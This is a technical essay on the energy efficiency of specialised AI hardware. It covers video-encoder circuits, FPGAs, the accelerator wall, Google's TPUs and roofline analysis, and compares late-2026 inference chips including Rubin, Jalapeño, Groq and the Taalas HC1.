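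The dedicated circuit has no instructions. It also keeps each pixel next to the arithmetic and uses it, say, 100 times before fetching another, which lowers each use's share of the cache read's energy to 0.0125 picojoules. Dally estimates that holding the pixel there takes about as much energy as an addition, so D comes to 0.0425 picojoules. The custom design in the table has the same storage but needs one instruction for every 256 operations.

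| Design | N | A | C/N | D | Total (pJ) | Multiple of dedicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 1 | 0.03 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 550 |
| Wide | 16 | 0.03 | 1.9 | 1.25 | 3.2 | 44 |
| Custom | 256 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 2.6 |
| Dedicated | none | 0.03 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 1 |

The ratios are close to the real encoder's 500, 50 and 3. The match is partly luck, since the number of reuses is a guess and the encoder study used an older, 90-nanometre process. But a few plausible numbers are enough to produce a 500-fold gap, even with identical transistors.

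The dedicated circuit has a much smaller advantage when the arithmetic itself uses a lot of energy. *Dark Memory* gives a figure of 20 picojoules for a 64-bit floating-point multiplication. If the wide design reads one number from the cache for each multiplication, it uses about 32 picojoules, while the dedicated circuit uses a little over 20. The dedicated circuit is therefore only about 1.6 times as efficient.

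The dedicated circuit has even less of an advantage when each number comes from main memory and the program uses it once. D is then at least 160 picojoules per pixel for both designs, and the dedicated circuit saves about 1 per cent. Saving more energy requires changing the algorithm or the memory. The company UPMEM, for example, puts small processors inside memory chips. By its own figures, quoted by Lee and Bruck, this raises the energy of a 64-bit operation from 10 to 20 picojoules but cuts the energy of data movement from 3,000 to 150 picojoules. An academic evaluation of the real hardware found that energy use fell by 11 to 20 per cent for some database operations and rose by 58 per cent for others.

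### What flexibility requires

A programmable chip needs some control energy to select each operation, but flexibility does not require C to be large. Dally gives 250 picojoules for one instruction on the ARM Cortex-A15, a processor that rearranges its instructions as it runs, and 0.032 picojoules for a 16-bit addition in the same 28-nanometre technology. Rearranging instructions makes a single sequential program run faster. A simpler processor can run the same programs with less energy per instruction, so this part of C is used for speed. A video encoder has plenty of parallel work, so most of that energy would be wasted on it.

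Flexibility limits N more directly. A chip that runs many programs needs instructions that many programs can use, and these tend to perform small operations. An instruction that computes the 256 differences of the block search is useful to an H.264 encoder but not to a spreadsheet. A programmable chip can still be efficient when a lot of software uses the same large operation. For example, an NVIDIA instruction that multiplies small matrices of 8-bit numbers uses 160 picojoules for arithmetic and 30 for overhead, so overhead is only 16 per cent of the total.

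Flexibility also raises D. In a fixed circuit, a result goes down a short wire to the one place that uses it. A processor must write the result to shared storage, where any later instruction can access it, and then read it back. Fetching 64 bits to use only 8, by contrast, is a mismatch between hardware and data, which wider instructions fix without reducing flexibility.

In the encoder study, parallel instructions cut energy use roughly tenfold without making the processor less flexible, because many programs can use them. Cutting it by a further factor of about 17 required circuits that only help with video. The modified processor could still run any program, but it would run most of them no more efficiently than before. Giving up programmability altogether would have reduced energy use by only about another factor of three.

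The video circuits took considerable design work, with two or three special units for each part of the algorithm. They also sit idle when nobody is encoding video.

### Flexible wiring

FPGAs, the chips whose wiring the owner can change, have a different overhead. An FPGA configured as a video encoder fetches no instructions, so C/N is zero. But its logic is made of lookup tables, small memories that hold the output for every combination of inputs, connected by programmable switches. Signals travel further and pass through more transistors than in a fixed circuit, which raises A and D.

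*Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007) compares an Altera FPGA with a fixed chip, both at 90 nanometres, by putting the same circuits through the design software for each. Some of the circuits could use the multipliers and memories built into the FPGA as fixed blocks.

| Parts of the FPGA used | Area (fixed chip = 1) | Delay | Switching power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables only | 35 | 3.4 | 14 |
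| With fixed multipliers | 25 | 3.5 | 12 |
| With fixed memories | 33 | 3.5 | 14 |
| With both | 18 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

The delays are for the fastest FPGAs on sale. With the slowest ones, which Kuon and Rose consider a fairer comparison, the FPGA was 4.1 to 4.8 times slower. If both chips run at the same clock rate, the power ratio is also the ratio of energy per operation.

The wiring accounts for most of the area. In a similar FPGA that Kuon and Rose modelled, the lookup tables and the storage cells beside them took up 3.4 per cent of the area, and nearly all the rest made the connections programmable. That overhead alone would make the FPGA about 29 times as large as a fixed chip.

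The measurements leave out leakage because the results for it were too inconsistent to use. The ratio to the fixed chip's leakage ranged from 87 under typical conditions to 5.4 in the worst case. The fixed chips were also not the best possible, because software assembled them from a library of standard gates. Kuon and Rose cite earlier work that found such chips use three to ten times the power of circuits that engineers design in full detail.

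The figures date from 2007, but the fixed blocks probably still have the same effect. An FPGA with many of them is more efficient when a job needs those blocks and wastes area when it doesn't. Kuon and Rose estimated that a circuit that used every block on their FPGA would need only 4.7 times the area of a fixed chip. Like the video circuits in the modified processor, the blocks save energy and area by giving up flexibility in only part of the chip.

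### The accelerator wall

The encoder study compared different kinds of hardware at one time. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) examined how much specialised chips improve after the first one. New chips usually have better transistors as well as better designs, so Fuchs and Wentzlaff had to separate the two gains. They used the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model what a chip's transistors should be able to do, given its manufacturing generation, area, clock rate and power. They then divided each chip's actual improvement by the improvement the model predicted, and called the result the chip specialisation return. A return of 1 means that the design makes no better use of its transistors than the chip it is compared with.

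Bitcoin mining is a good test of how far design alone can improve a dedicated chip, because the task never changes and miners earn more with a more efficient chip. They repeatedly apply SHA-256, a fixed procedure that scrambles data into a 256-bit number, until they find an input whose result meets a set condition. Between the 130-nanometre mining chips of around 2013 and the 16-nanometre chips of 2016, the number of attempts per second per square millimetre rose 510-fold. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, and better design for the remaining factor of 1.7.

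The large gain from specialisation came earlier, with the move from processors to dedicated chips. Over a wider set of chips, Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that the best dedicated miner did about 600 times as much work per square millimetre as the worst, and 600,000 times as much as an ordinary AMD processor. By this measure, even the worst dedicated chip was about 1,000 times better than the processor. For energy efficiency, the return from specialisation declined across successive dedicated chips. Miners had moved from 110- to 28-nanometre chips in only 15 months, and designers did not make full use of the new transistors.

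The results for video decoders, which turn compressed video back into pictures, were similar. Across dedicated decoder chips published between 2006 and 2017, speed rose by a factor of up to 64 and pixels per joule by a factor of up to 34. For the best chips, the specialisation return was below 1, meaning that their transistors had improved more than their performance. One of them had about 36 times as many transistors as the oldest chip. Part of the apparent decline may come from counting pixels, since a pixel in a newer video format can take more work to decode.

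The formula shows why most of the energy saving from specialisation comes with the first dedicated circuit, which removes the instructions and most of the data movement. In the worked example, this cuts the energy per operation from 40 picojoules to 0.07, of which 0.03 is the arithmetic. A perfect redesign with the same transistors could then reduce the energy by at most a further factor of 2.4. Savings beyond that require better transistors, shorter numbers or an algorithm that needs fewer operations.

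Hardly any better algorithm is available for SHA-256. Fuchs and Wentzlaff mention one trick, ASICBoost, which gave a one-time improvement of 20 per cent. An article in the blog Computer Architecture Today calls this computational confinement, meaning that when a task has one fixed and simple implementation, designers can improve little once they have a reasonable chip. Splitting the work among more parallel units helps only while the chip can power them. Designers can also fuse several steps into one, but in the extreme case this requires a table of every possible answer, with 65,536 entries for two 8-bit inputs and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for two 32-bit inputs.

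Younger fields had more to gain from specialisation. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also studied FPGAs running AlexNet and VGG-16, two neural networks for recognising images. The specialisation return rose by up to six times within a few years, partly because researchers found ways to do the same calculation with fewer multiplications. The best-performing designs, however, led because they used more of the FPGA's resources. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the return to level off in this field too as it matured.

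They also projected how much further each kind of chip could improve, assuming 5 nanometres would be the last generation of transistors.

| Chip | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|
| Video decoders | 1.2 to 14 times |
| GPUs for graphics | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| FPGAs for image recognition | 2.7 to 3.5 times |
| Bitcoin miners | 1.4 to 5 times |

The assumption was wrong. Manufacturers now make chips at 3 nanometres and below, so these figures are no longer upper limits. The ranges are wide because the forecast depends heavily on the curve the researchers fitted to past chips. The split between gains from design and gains from transistors is more reliable because it does not depend on the forecast. It is still not exact, because using 36 times as many transistors takes design skill, and the method counts the resulting gain as part of the transistors' share.

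Many dedicated circuits also take up a lot of a chip's area. *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (2026) therefore proposes making accelerators slightly more general, so that one reconfigurable circuit can replace several fixed ones. This would save significant chip area, and it matters more as people keep their chips for longer.

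## Google's TPU and other chips for matrix multiplication

A circuit that multiplies matrices gets far more use than one that encodes video, because matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in neural networks for speech, images, translation and text. In 2013 Google's engineers projected that if each user did three minutes of voice search a day and CPUs ran the speech-recognition networks, the company would have to double its data centres. Google therefore designed and deployed a chip to run neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 15 months. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes this first version, which could run trained networks but not train them.

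### Why matrices suit a dedicated circuit

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications and about as many additions, but the matrices contain only 2n² numbers, so each number is used in n multiplications. When n is 1,000, a chip can do two billion operations while fetching only two million numbers from memory, provided it stores each number nearby until it is no longer needed.

The operations also happen in the same order whatever the numbers are, so engineers can lay out the wires in advance to bring each number to where the next step needs it. Both overheads in the formula from the video encoder, E = A + C/N + D, are therefore small, because one instruction can start a very large number of operations and each fetch serves many of them.

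### A systolic array, cycle by cycle

The first TPU did its multiplications in a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that pass numbers to their neighbours in step. The name comes from systole, the contraction of the heart, because data moves through the grid in regular pulses. The TPU's grid was 256 by 256 cells, but a 2-by-2 grid is enough to show how it works.

Suppose a network layer has the weights (parameters) 1 and 2 in its first row and 3 and 4 in its second, and receives two inputs, (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each cell holds one weight throughout. In every cycle, a cell multiplies the number arriving from its left by its weight and adds the sum arriving from above. It then passes the number to the right and the new sum down. The second number of each input enters the bottom row one cycle after the first enters the top row, so that its product is added to the correct sum.

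| Cycle | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = **23** | |
| 3 | | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 8 × 3 = **31** | 10 + 6 × 4 = **34** |
| 4 | | | | 14 + 8 × 4 = **46** |

The numbers in bold are the results that leave the bottom of the grid, (23, 34) for the first input and (31, 46) for the second. The grid did eight multiplications but read only four input numbers. The intermediate sums 5, 7, 10 and 14 went straight to the cell below, so the chip never wrote them to memory. A third input would enter the top left cell in cycle 3 and add only one cycle to the total.

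When the full grid is busy, it does 65,536 multiplications per cycle and reads 256 new input numbers, each of which it uses 256 times. At 700 megahertz, this comes to 92 × 10¹² operations per second, counting additions as well as multiplications. A single 12-byte instruction can keep the grid busy for thousands of cycles. Control circuits take up 2 per cent of the chip, which has no caches, does not reorder its instructions and does not predict which way a program will branch.

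### The 2017 comparison

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with Intel's Haswell CPU and NVIDIA's K80 GPU, which Google's data centres used at the same time. They ran six networks that represented 95 per cent of Google's inference work. The table's figures are relative to the CPU, which is set to 1. The lower figure in each range is the unweighted geometric mean for the six networks, and the higher one weights them by how much Google used each.

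| Measure | K80 GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.1 to 1.9 | 14.5 to 29.2 |
| Speed per watt, whole server | 1.2 to 2.1 | 17 to 34 |
| Speed per watt, without the host CPUs | 1.7 to 2.9 | 41 to 83 |

These chips date from 2015, before GPUs had matrix circuits. Google also ran the K80 at 560 megahertz instead of the 875 it could reach, to stay within its servers' power and cooling limits. Part of the TPU's advantage came from using 8-bit integers, which can take a sixth of the energy to multiply that 16-bit floating-point numbers do. Another part came from limits on response time. One network had to return results within 7 milliseconds, and at that limit the GPU reached only 37 per cent of its maximum throughput, while the TPU reached 80 per cent.

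The TPU was inefficient at low load, drawing 88 per cent of its full power at a tenth of full load, because the development schedule had left no time for energy-saving features. Even at full load, it averaged 23 per cent of its peak arithmetic rate on the six networks. On four of them, it spent much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

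A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it does for each byte it fetches from memory. If a chip can do P operations per second and its memory delivers B bytes per second, a program with intensity I can run no faster than

rate = min(P, I × B)

This is called the roofline model because a graph of the rate against I slopes upward and then goes flat, like a roof. The corner is at I = P/B. Memory limits the speed to the left of the corner, and arithmetic limits it to the right.

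For the first TPU, P was 92 × 10¹² operations per second and B was 34 × 10⁹ bytes per second, so the corner was at about 2,700 operations per byte. The most common kind of network it ran processed 200 inputs at a time. Each one-byte weight was used in one multiplication and one addition per input, or 400 operations in total. The model predicts 400 × 34 × 10⁹, or 13.6 × 10¹², operations per second. Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.3 × 10¹² on one such network.

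Google also modelled changes to the TPU's design. Giving it the GPU's type of memory would have roughly tripled its speed, but a faster clock alone would have made almost no difference. Enlarging the grid from 256 by 256 cells to 512 by 512 would have made the chip slightly slower. A matrix of 600 by 600 weights needs nine loads of the smaller grid and only four of the larger, but each of the four takes four times as long, and more of the cells are unused.

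### One user and many

Generating text for a single user has extremely low intensity. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip must fetch every parameter again for every token.

A model with 100 billion parameters of 4 bits each takes up 50 gigabytes. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware, so it needs 2.27 milliseconds to read the model once. Computing one token takes 200 billion operations, which Rubin can do in 0.0057 milliseconds at its dense 4-bit rate of 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The chip can fetch data and calculate at the same time, so each step takes as long as the slower of the two.

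| Users | Reading | Arithmetic | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27 ms | 0.006 ms | 440 | 440 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 2.27 ms | 0.57 ms | 440 | 44,000 | 25% |
| 400 | 2.27 ms | 2.29 ms | 437 | 175,000 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.27 ms | 5.71 ms | 175 | 175,000 | 100% |

Processing several users' tokens together is called batching. Up to about 400 users, it raises the total number of tokens processed per second without slowing anyone down. It also saves energy, because the chip reads each weight from memory once for the whole batch, and reading a number takes far more energy than multiplying it.

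Real services do worse than the table because of the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a conversation. The chip reads this cache again for each new token, and each user needs a separate one, although all users share the parameters. If each cache takes one gigabyte, the parameters and the caches of 238 users fill Rubin's 288 gigabytes of memory. Each step then reads all 288 gigabytes, which takes 13 milliseconds, so each user gets 76 tokens per second. The arithmetic on the parameters runs at only a tenth of the chip's peak rate.

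Many current models are also mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only some of the blocks of parameters. If each token uses one block in eight, a batch of 400 gives each block about 50 tokens, so an operator needs 3,200 users to reach the corner of the roofline.

A chip reads a prompt much more efficiently than it writes an answer, because it has all the prompt's tokens from the start and can process thousands of them each time it fetches the weights. Speculative decoding brings some of this efficiency to writing. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and discards the wrong ones. The output is the same as the large model's own. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) explains that the check takes hardly longer than producing one token, because the time goes into reading the weights. *OpenAI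 Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) estimates that speculative decoding cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five.

### Matrix units in GPUs

GPU makers adopted the idea by adding matrix circuits to programmable chips. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 896 of these circuits, called Tensor Cores, with four in each of its 224 processing blocks. By NVIDIA's figures, the chip's ordinary circuits do 130 × 10¹² 32-bit operations per second, while the Tensor Cores do 2,000 × 10¹² in TF32, a format that drops some digits of 32-bit numbers before multiplying them. Most of the chip's speed is therefore available only to programs that can use the Tensor Cores.

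A GPU's matrix circuits work on small tiles, while the current TPU, Ironwood, still has grids of 256 by 256 cells. A larger grid uses each number more times per read, but it also wastes more cells when a matrix doesn't fit, because software has to fill the gaps with zeros. A language model relates each token to earlier ones through a step called attention, which it divides among parallel "heads". Each head in Meta's Llama 3 8B is 128 numbers wide, so the attention multiplications can use at most half of Ironwood's grid, Ibarra and colleagues calculate. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has heads 64 wide and can use at most a quarter. A GPU loses very little at either width because its tiles are smaller.

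### The end of shorter numbers

Halving the precision lets the same memory deliver twice as many numbers per second and shrinks the circuits that multiply them. On the first TPU, 8-bit arithmetic was four times as fast as 16-bit, as the square rule for multiplication predicts. On Rubin, going from 8 to 4 bits doubles the rate.

Going from 64 bits to 4 takes four halvings, and only two more are possible before a number is a single bit. A 2-bit number has only four possible values, and a 1-bit number has two. Ibarra and colleagues report that models already lose quality when served at 4 bits instead of 8. A developer could compensate by adding parameters, but they would use up some of the memory and arithmetic saved by using smaller numbers.

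Halving the number of bits also saves less as formats get shorter. NVIDIA's 4-bit format attaches an 8-bit scale factor to every block of 16 numbers, so each number takes 4.5 bits. A 2-bit format with the same blocks and scale factors would take 2.5 bits, a saving of 44 per cent instead of 50. Sums also need more digits than the numbers that go into them. The first TPU multiplied 8-bit numbers but added up the products in 32 bits, and the circuit that does the adding does not get smaller when the inputs do.

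### The chips of late 2026

Designers have little numerical precision left to remove, so they have turned to the balance between arithmetic and memory. The table gives the corner of the roofline for four current chips and the number of users at which text generation reaches that corner, ignoring caches. The figures for Google's chips come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), and those for OpenAI's Jalapeño come from Shan and colleagues.

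| Chip | Main purpose | 4-bit FLOP per second | Memory (terabytes per second) | FLOP per byte at the corner | Users at the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8t | training | 12.6 × 10¹⁵ | 6.5 | 1,930 | 480 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | both | 35 × 10¹⁵ | 22 | 1,590 | 400 |
| Google TPU 8i | inference | 10.1 × 10¹⁵ | 8.6 | 1,170 | 290 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | inference | 13.4 × 10¹⁵ | 15.4 | 870 | 220 |

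The inference chips have more memory bandwidth for their arithmetic, so they need fewer users to stay busy.

The eighth generation of Google's TPUs, announced in April 2026, is the first with separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i). TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, three times as much as TPU 8t, so more of the KV cache can stay on the chip. Its network also connects 1,024 chips with at most 7 hops between any two, compared with 16 in the older grid-like arrangement. This helps mixture-of-experts models, in which a token may have to go to any chip. In exchange, Google left the SparseCores out of TPU 8i but kept them in TPU 8t. These circuits look up scattered entries in large tables. TPU 8i can still do such lookups, but it is presumably a poor choice for programs that mostly do them.

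Google's chips are individually slower than NVIDIA's, but they can be cheaper to use. When Ibarra and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3.5 at 8 bits and 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost about $0.18 on Ironwood and $0.22 on NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell GPU. Ironwood has no 4-bit circuits, so NVIDIA still leads for models that run at 4 bits.

NVIDIA's Rubin chip can train and run almost any neural network, but NVIDIA gave up much of the 64-bit speed that scientific simulation needs. Rubin is also poorly suited to answering a single user quickly, because faster arithmetic does not make the parameters arrive from memory sooner. To fill that gap, NVIDIA licensed technology in December 2025 from Groq, whose founder, Jonathan Ross, had worked on the first TPU. Groq says that the licence is non-exclusive and that it remains an independent company, although Ross and other staff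 moved to NVIDIA. Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* values the deal at $20 billion.

The Groq 3 chip keeps parameters in 500 megabytes of on-chip memory. NVIDIA rates this memory's bandwidth at 150 terabytes per second, seven times Rubin's. One hundred of these chips could hold the 50-gigabyte model from the example and read all of it in 3.3 microseconds. Actual generation is much slower. In a benchmark that NVIDIA cites, a Groq system produced 3,400 tokens per second from a model with 31 billion parameters, or one every 290 microseconds. A network's layers have to run in order, and the chips have to exchange results between layers, which probably takes most of that time.

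A rack of 256 Groq chips has 128 gigabytes of fast memory, less than half as much as a single Rubin GPU. A model with a trillion 4-bit parameters would need four racks before storing any caches. Each rack also has 12 terabytes of ordinary memory, but using it for every token would lose the chips' speed advantage. NVIDIA therefore uses Rubin GPUs to process long prompts and both kinds of chip to generate tokens.

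OpenAI designed **Jalapeño** with Broadcom solely to run language models (OpenAI, 2026). Its systolic array is like the TPU's but also accepts small matrices, so oddly shaped matrices leave less of it unused. Each group of processor cores has its own nearby slice of memory, which avoids much of the data traffic across the chip. Unlike the first TPU, Jalapeño has caches and reorders instructions as it runs them. OpenAI chose these features to cut the fixed delays that slow other chips on small batches.

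SemiAnalysis ran its benchmark in OpenAI's laboratory with the company's engineers. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more tokens per joule than Blackwell in almost all scenarios. Jalapeño generated over 700 tokens per second for a single user on the model DeepSeek R1. It did this without speculative decoding, which the NVIDIA systems used.

Blackwell is easier to beat than Rubin, which has the same new generation of memory as Jalapeño. Compared with the Rubin results that NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave published in July, Jalapeño still performed better per megawatt and about the same per dollar. All these tests used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Long conversations in which an AI agent repeatedly uses tools put more strain on cache handling, so the ranking could change there.

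Judging by the specifications, Jalapeño's advantage probably comes from moving more data per joule, which matters more than arithmetic per joule for generating text. At its rated 700 watts, Jalapeño does 1.9 × 10¹³ 4-bit FLOP per joule, compared with 1.5 × 10¹³ for Rubin at 2,300 watts. When limited to 1,800 watts, Rubin does about as many FLOP per joule as Jalapeño. But Jalapeño's memory delivers 22 billion bytes per joule of chip power, while Rubin's delivers about 10 billion at 2,300 watts.

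Jalapeño remains programmable, and OpenAI's engineers have run the video game Doom on it, but OpenAI gave up the ability to train models on it. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that the company still depends heavily on NVIDIA and others for training. The same Jalapeño chips handle both prompts and answers, a kind of flexibility that NVIDIA's pairing gives up. The mix of prompts and answers changes through the day, so with separate pools, a chip in one pool can sit idle when the work is in the other. Separate pools can still be more efficient where demand is large and steady.

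### The hardware lottery

The designers of every chip in the table assumed that AI would continue to consist mainly of matrix multiplication. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that such assumptions help decide which research succeeds. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

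The main example in Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the field did not widely accept deep networks until about 2012. CPUs were bad at matrix multiplication, and most of the specialised AI machines of the time were designed for programs that reasoned with logical rules. Deep networks became practical only when researchers started using GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

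Hooker thinks specialised chips make it more expensive to try ideas that don't suit them. She cites a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard on capsule networks, a design for image recognition meant to cope better with rotated objects. The networks' unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Chip makers have little reason to fix this. When Hooker wrote, a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so designers optimised for models that already had paying users. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models and suggests that hardware tuned for transformers, the attention-based design that nearly all these models use, could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion.

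*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also direct the design of hardware, and advises them to write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which also creates a market for those chips. TPU 8i is an example of hardware designed around existing algorithms. According to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the company sized its on-chip memory for the KV caches of reasoning models.

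The TPU's history supports both sides. In 2016, before the transformer existed, almost all of the TPU's work was running older kinds of neural network. Ten years later, TPUs run transformers on a grid of the same size, so a circuit for matrix multiplication was general enough for a design its makers had not foreseen. However, researchers may have settled on transformers partly because these models consist of large matrix multiplications, which is what Hooker's argument predicts. A chip can also be finished too early for its designers to adapt it to new models. According to SemiAnalysis, Google designed its TPUv4i for inference but could not use it to run PaLM, its best language model at the time.

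Engineers do optimize code for some models that depart from the standard design. Qwen3.5 replaces part of its attention with a recurrent step, in which the chip adds a correction Δkᵀ to a stored matrix S and multiplies the result by a vector q. In that order, the TPU's matrix unit has to wait for the addition. Engineers rewrote (S + Δkᵀ)q as Sq + Δ(kᵀq) so that the matrix unit could start on Sq at once, which raised throughput by 3 to 4 per cent. But Qwen3.5 is popular and backed by a large company. Ibarra and colleagues observe that few engineers can write such code, and that it makes sense for Google to begin with models whose shapes already suit its chips.

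Hooker admits that her claim is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different hardware. But trying an unusual idea is getting easier, at least on the software side. OpenAI had no code for running DeepSeek's form of attention on Jalapeño until the benchmark required it. Codex, OpenAI's coding model, then wrote the code without help from the company's specialists. A coding model could also help a researcher give an unfamiliar network a fairer trial. However, a network whose main steps are not matrix multiplications would still leave most of the chip idle, because better code cannot add circuits that the chip lacks.

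## The Taalas HC1: one language model wired into a chip

TPUs, GPUs and Jalapeño can switch from one language model to another because they read the parameters from memory, where software can replace them. Taalas, a company founded in Toronto in 2023, gave up this flexibility too. In February 2026 it presented the HC1, a chip that can run only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B because the model's parameters are fixed in its wiring.

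### Parameters as wiring

The HC1 has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres of silicon, close to the largest chip that current printing equipment can make. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) describes the chip's two kinds of memory. Mask ROM holds the model's eight billion parameters, which the factory sets permanently through the pattern of the metal. The SRAM next to it is ordinary writable memory and holds the KV cache and small adjustments to the model.

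Ljubisa Bajic, Taalas's chief executive, told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores a 4-bit parameter and multiplies by it. Taalas keeps the method secret, but its patent filings suggest how it might work. A 4-bit parameter has only 16 possible values, so an input has only 16 possible products, and Llama 3.1 8B multiplies some inputs by more than 14,000 parameters each. A shared circuit can therefore calculate the 16 products once and put them on 16 wires. If the input is 5 and a parameter is 3, that parameter's transistor connects to the wire that carries 15. These connections replace most of the multiplication, but the chip still has to add up the products.

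This design removes the main data movement in text generation, which is reading the model's parameters from external memory. At the 5 picojoules per bit that Ho and colleagues estimate, reading eight billion 4-bit parameters takes 0.16 joules. A GPU serving a single user spends that energy on every token. With 100 users in a batch, each token's share falls to 0.0016 joules, so batching alone saves most of the energy that the HC1's wiring would.

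The amount of SRAM limits the length of a conversation. Eight billion transistors hold the parameters, which leaves 45 billion. If all of these were used for SRAM, at six transistors per bit, they would store about 940 megabytes. Llama 3.1 8B adds 65,536 numbers to its KV cache for every token, so at 8 bits per number, the SRAM would hold about 14,000 tokens. The real limit must be much lower, because the adders and control circuits need transistors too. On a GPU, the same model can handle 128,000 tokens.

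Owners can still adjust the model a little with low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves a large matrix W unchanged in the wiring and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the chip calculates Wx + B(Ax). If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter is 16 numbers wide, A and B together have 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the 16.8 million in W, and they fit in the SRAM. An adapter can change the model's style or teach it a narrow task, but it probably can't turn an old model into a new one.

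### Speed and quality

Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* gives the HC1's speed as 17,000 tokens per second for each user, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 0.06 seconds. Taalas measured this itself, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* supports the claim, reporting almost 16,000 tokens per second from the company's public chatbot. For the same model on other hardware, the article gives 1,936 tokens per second for Cerebras's wafer-sized chip, 609 for Groq and about 230 for NVIDIA's H200, a Hopper-generation GPU.

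The figure of about 200 watts per card comes from Bajic, and none of the evidence above measures power. In August, Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) still described both the speed and the power as not yet independently validated.

The HC1 also runs a degraded version of Llama. Meta published the parameters at 16 bits, and Taalas reduced them to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits. Bajic concedes some loss of quality compared with GPUs. The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, by a contractor who worked on this compression for Taalas, says that it clearly affects quality. Neither gives test scores, so it is hard to know which model would make a fair comparison. If the compressed Llama performs no better than, say, a 4-billion-parameter model at higher precision, a GPU could run the smaller model instead with half the arithmetic.

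### Energy per token

People often compare the HC1 and a GPU by their speed for one user, but a GPU is least efficient when it serves only one user. Dividing each chip's power by its total tokens per second for all users gives a fairer comparison.

NVIDIA has reported about 12,000 tokens per second for a busy H200 running Llama 2 13B at 8 bits. Scaled by the number of parameters, that is about 19,500 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model. The Rubin figure is calculated, assuming that conversations average 1,500 tokens. Each user's cache then takes up 98 megabytes at 8 bits, so Rubin's 288 gigabytes hold the parameters and about 2,900 caches. Each pass through the full memory takes 13 milliseconds and yields one token for every user.

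| Chip and load | Precision of parameters | Process | Tokens per second, total | Power | Millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC1, one user | 3 and 6 bits | 6 nm | 17,000 | 200 W | 12 |
| H200, one user | probably 16 bits | 4 nm | 230 | 700 W | 3,000 |
| H200, many users | 8 bits | 4 nm | 19,500 | 700 W | 36 |
| Rubin, 2,900 users (calculated) | 4 bits | 3 nm | 221,000 | 2,300 W | 10 |

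The HC1's advantage over the H200 is therefore about 260-fold with one user and threefold with many. Rubin is slightly ahead of the HC1, although a real Rubin would not reach its full memory bandwidth and would use more energy per token than this estimate. The GPUs benefit from finer manufacturing processes, and moving the HC1 from 6 to 3 nanometres might roughly halve its energy use. The HC1 benefits from its lower precision. The table also leaves out the rest of the server. A server with ten HC1 cards draws 2,500 watts, which brings the HC1 to 15 millijoules per token.

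Each user of the busy Rubin would get 76 tokens per second, less than a two-hundredth of the HC1's speed. The HC1 is exceptionally fast at answering one person, but its energy use is ordinary for a current accelerator. It performs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, about a fifth of the MI355X's rated 4-bit efficiency.

One reason may be that most of the chip is idle at any moment, because only one of the model's 32 layers works on a user's token at a time. Taalas quotes only the rate per user, 17,000 tokens per second. If the other 31 layers can process other users' tokens at the same time, the HC1's total rate would be higher and its energy per token lower.

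### Models that need many chips

An HC1 holds 8 billion parameters, and Taalas expects its second-generation chip, the HC2, to hold about 20 billion. The number of chips a model needs is its parameter count divided by the capacity of one chip.

| Model | Parameters | HC1 chips | HC2 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 70 billion | 9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 84 | 34 |
| A larger model | 1 trillion | 125 | 50 |

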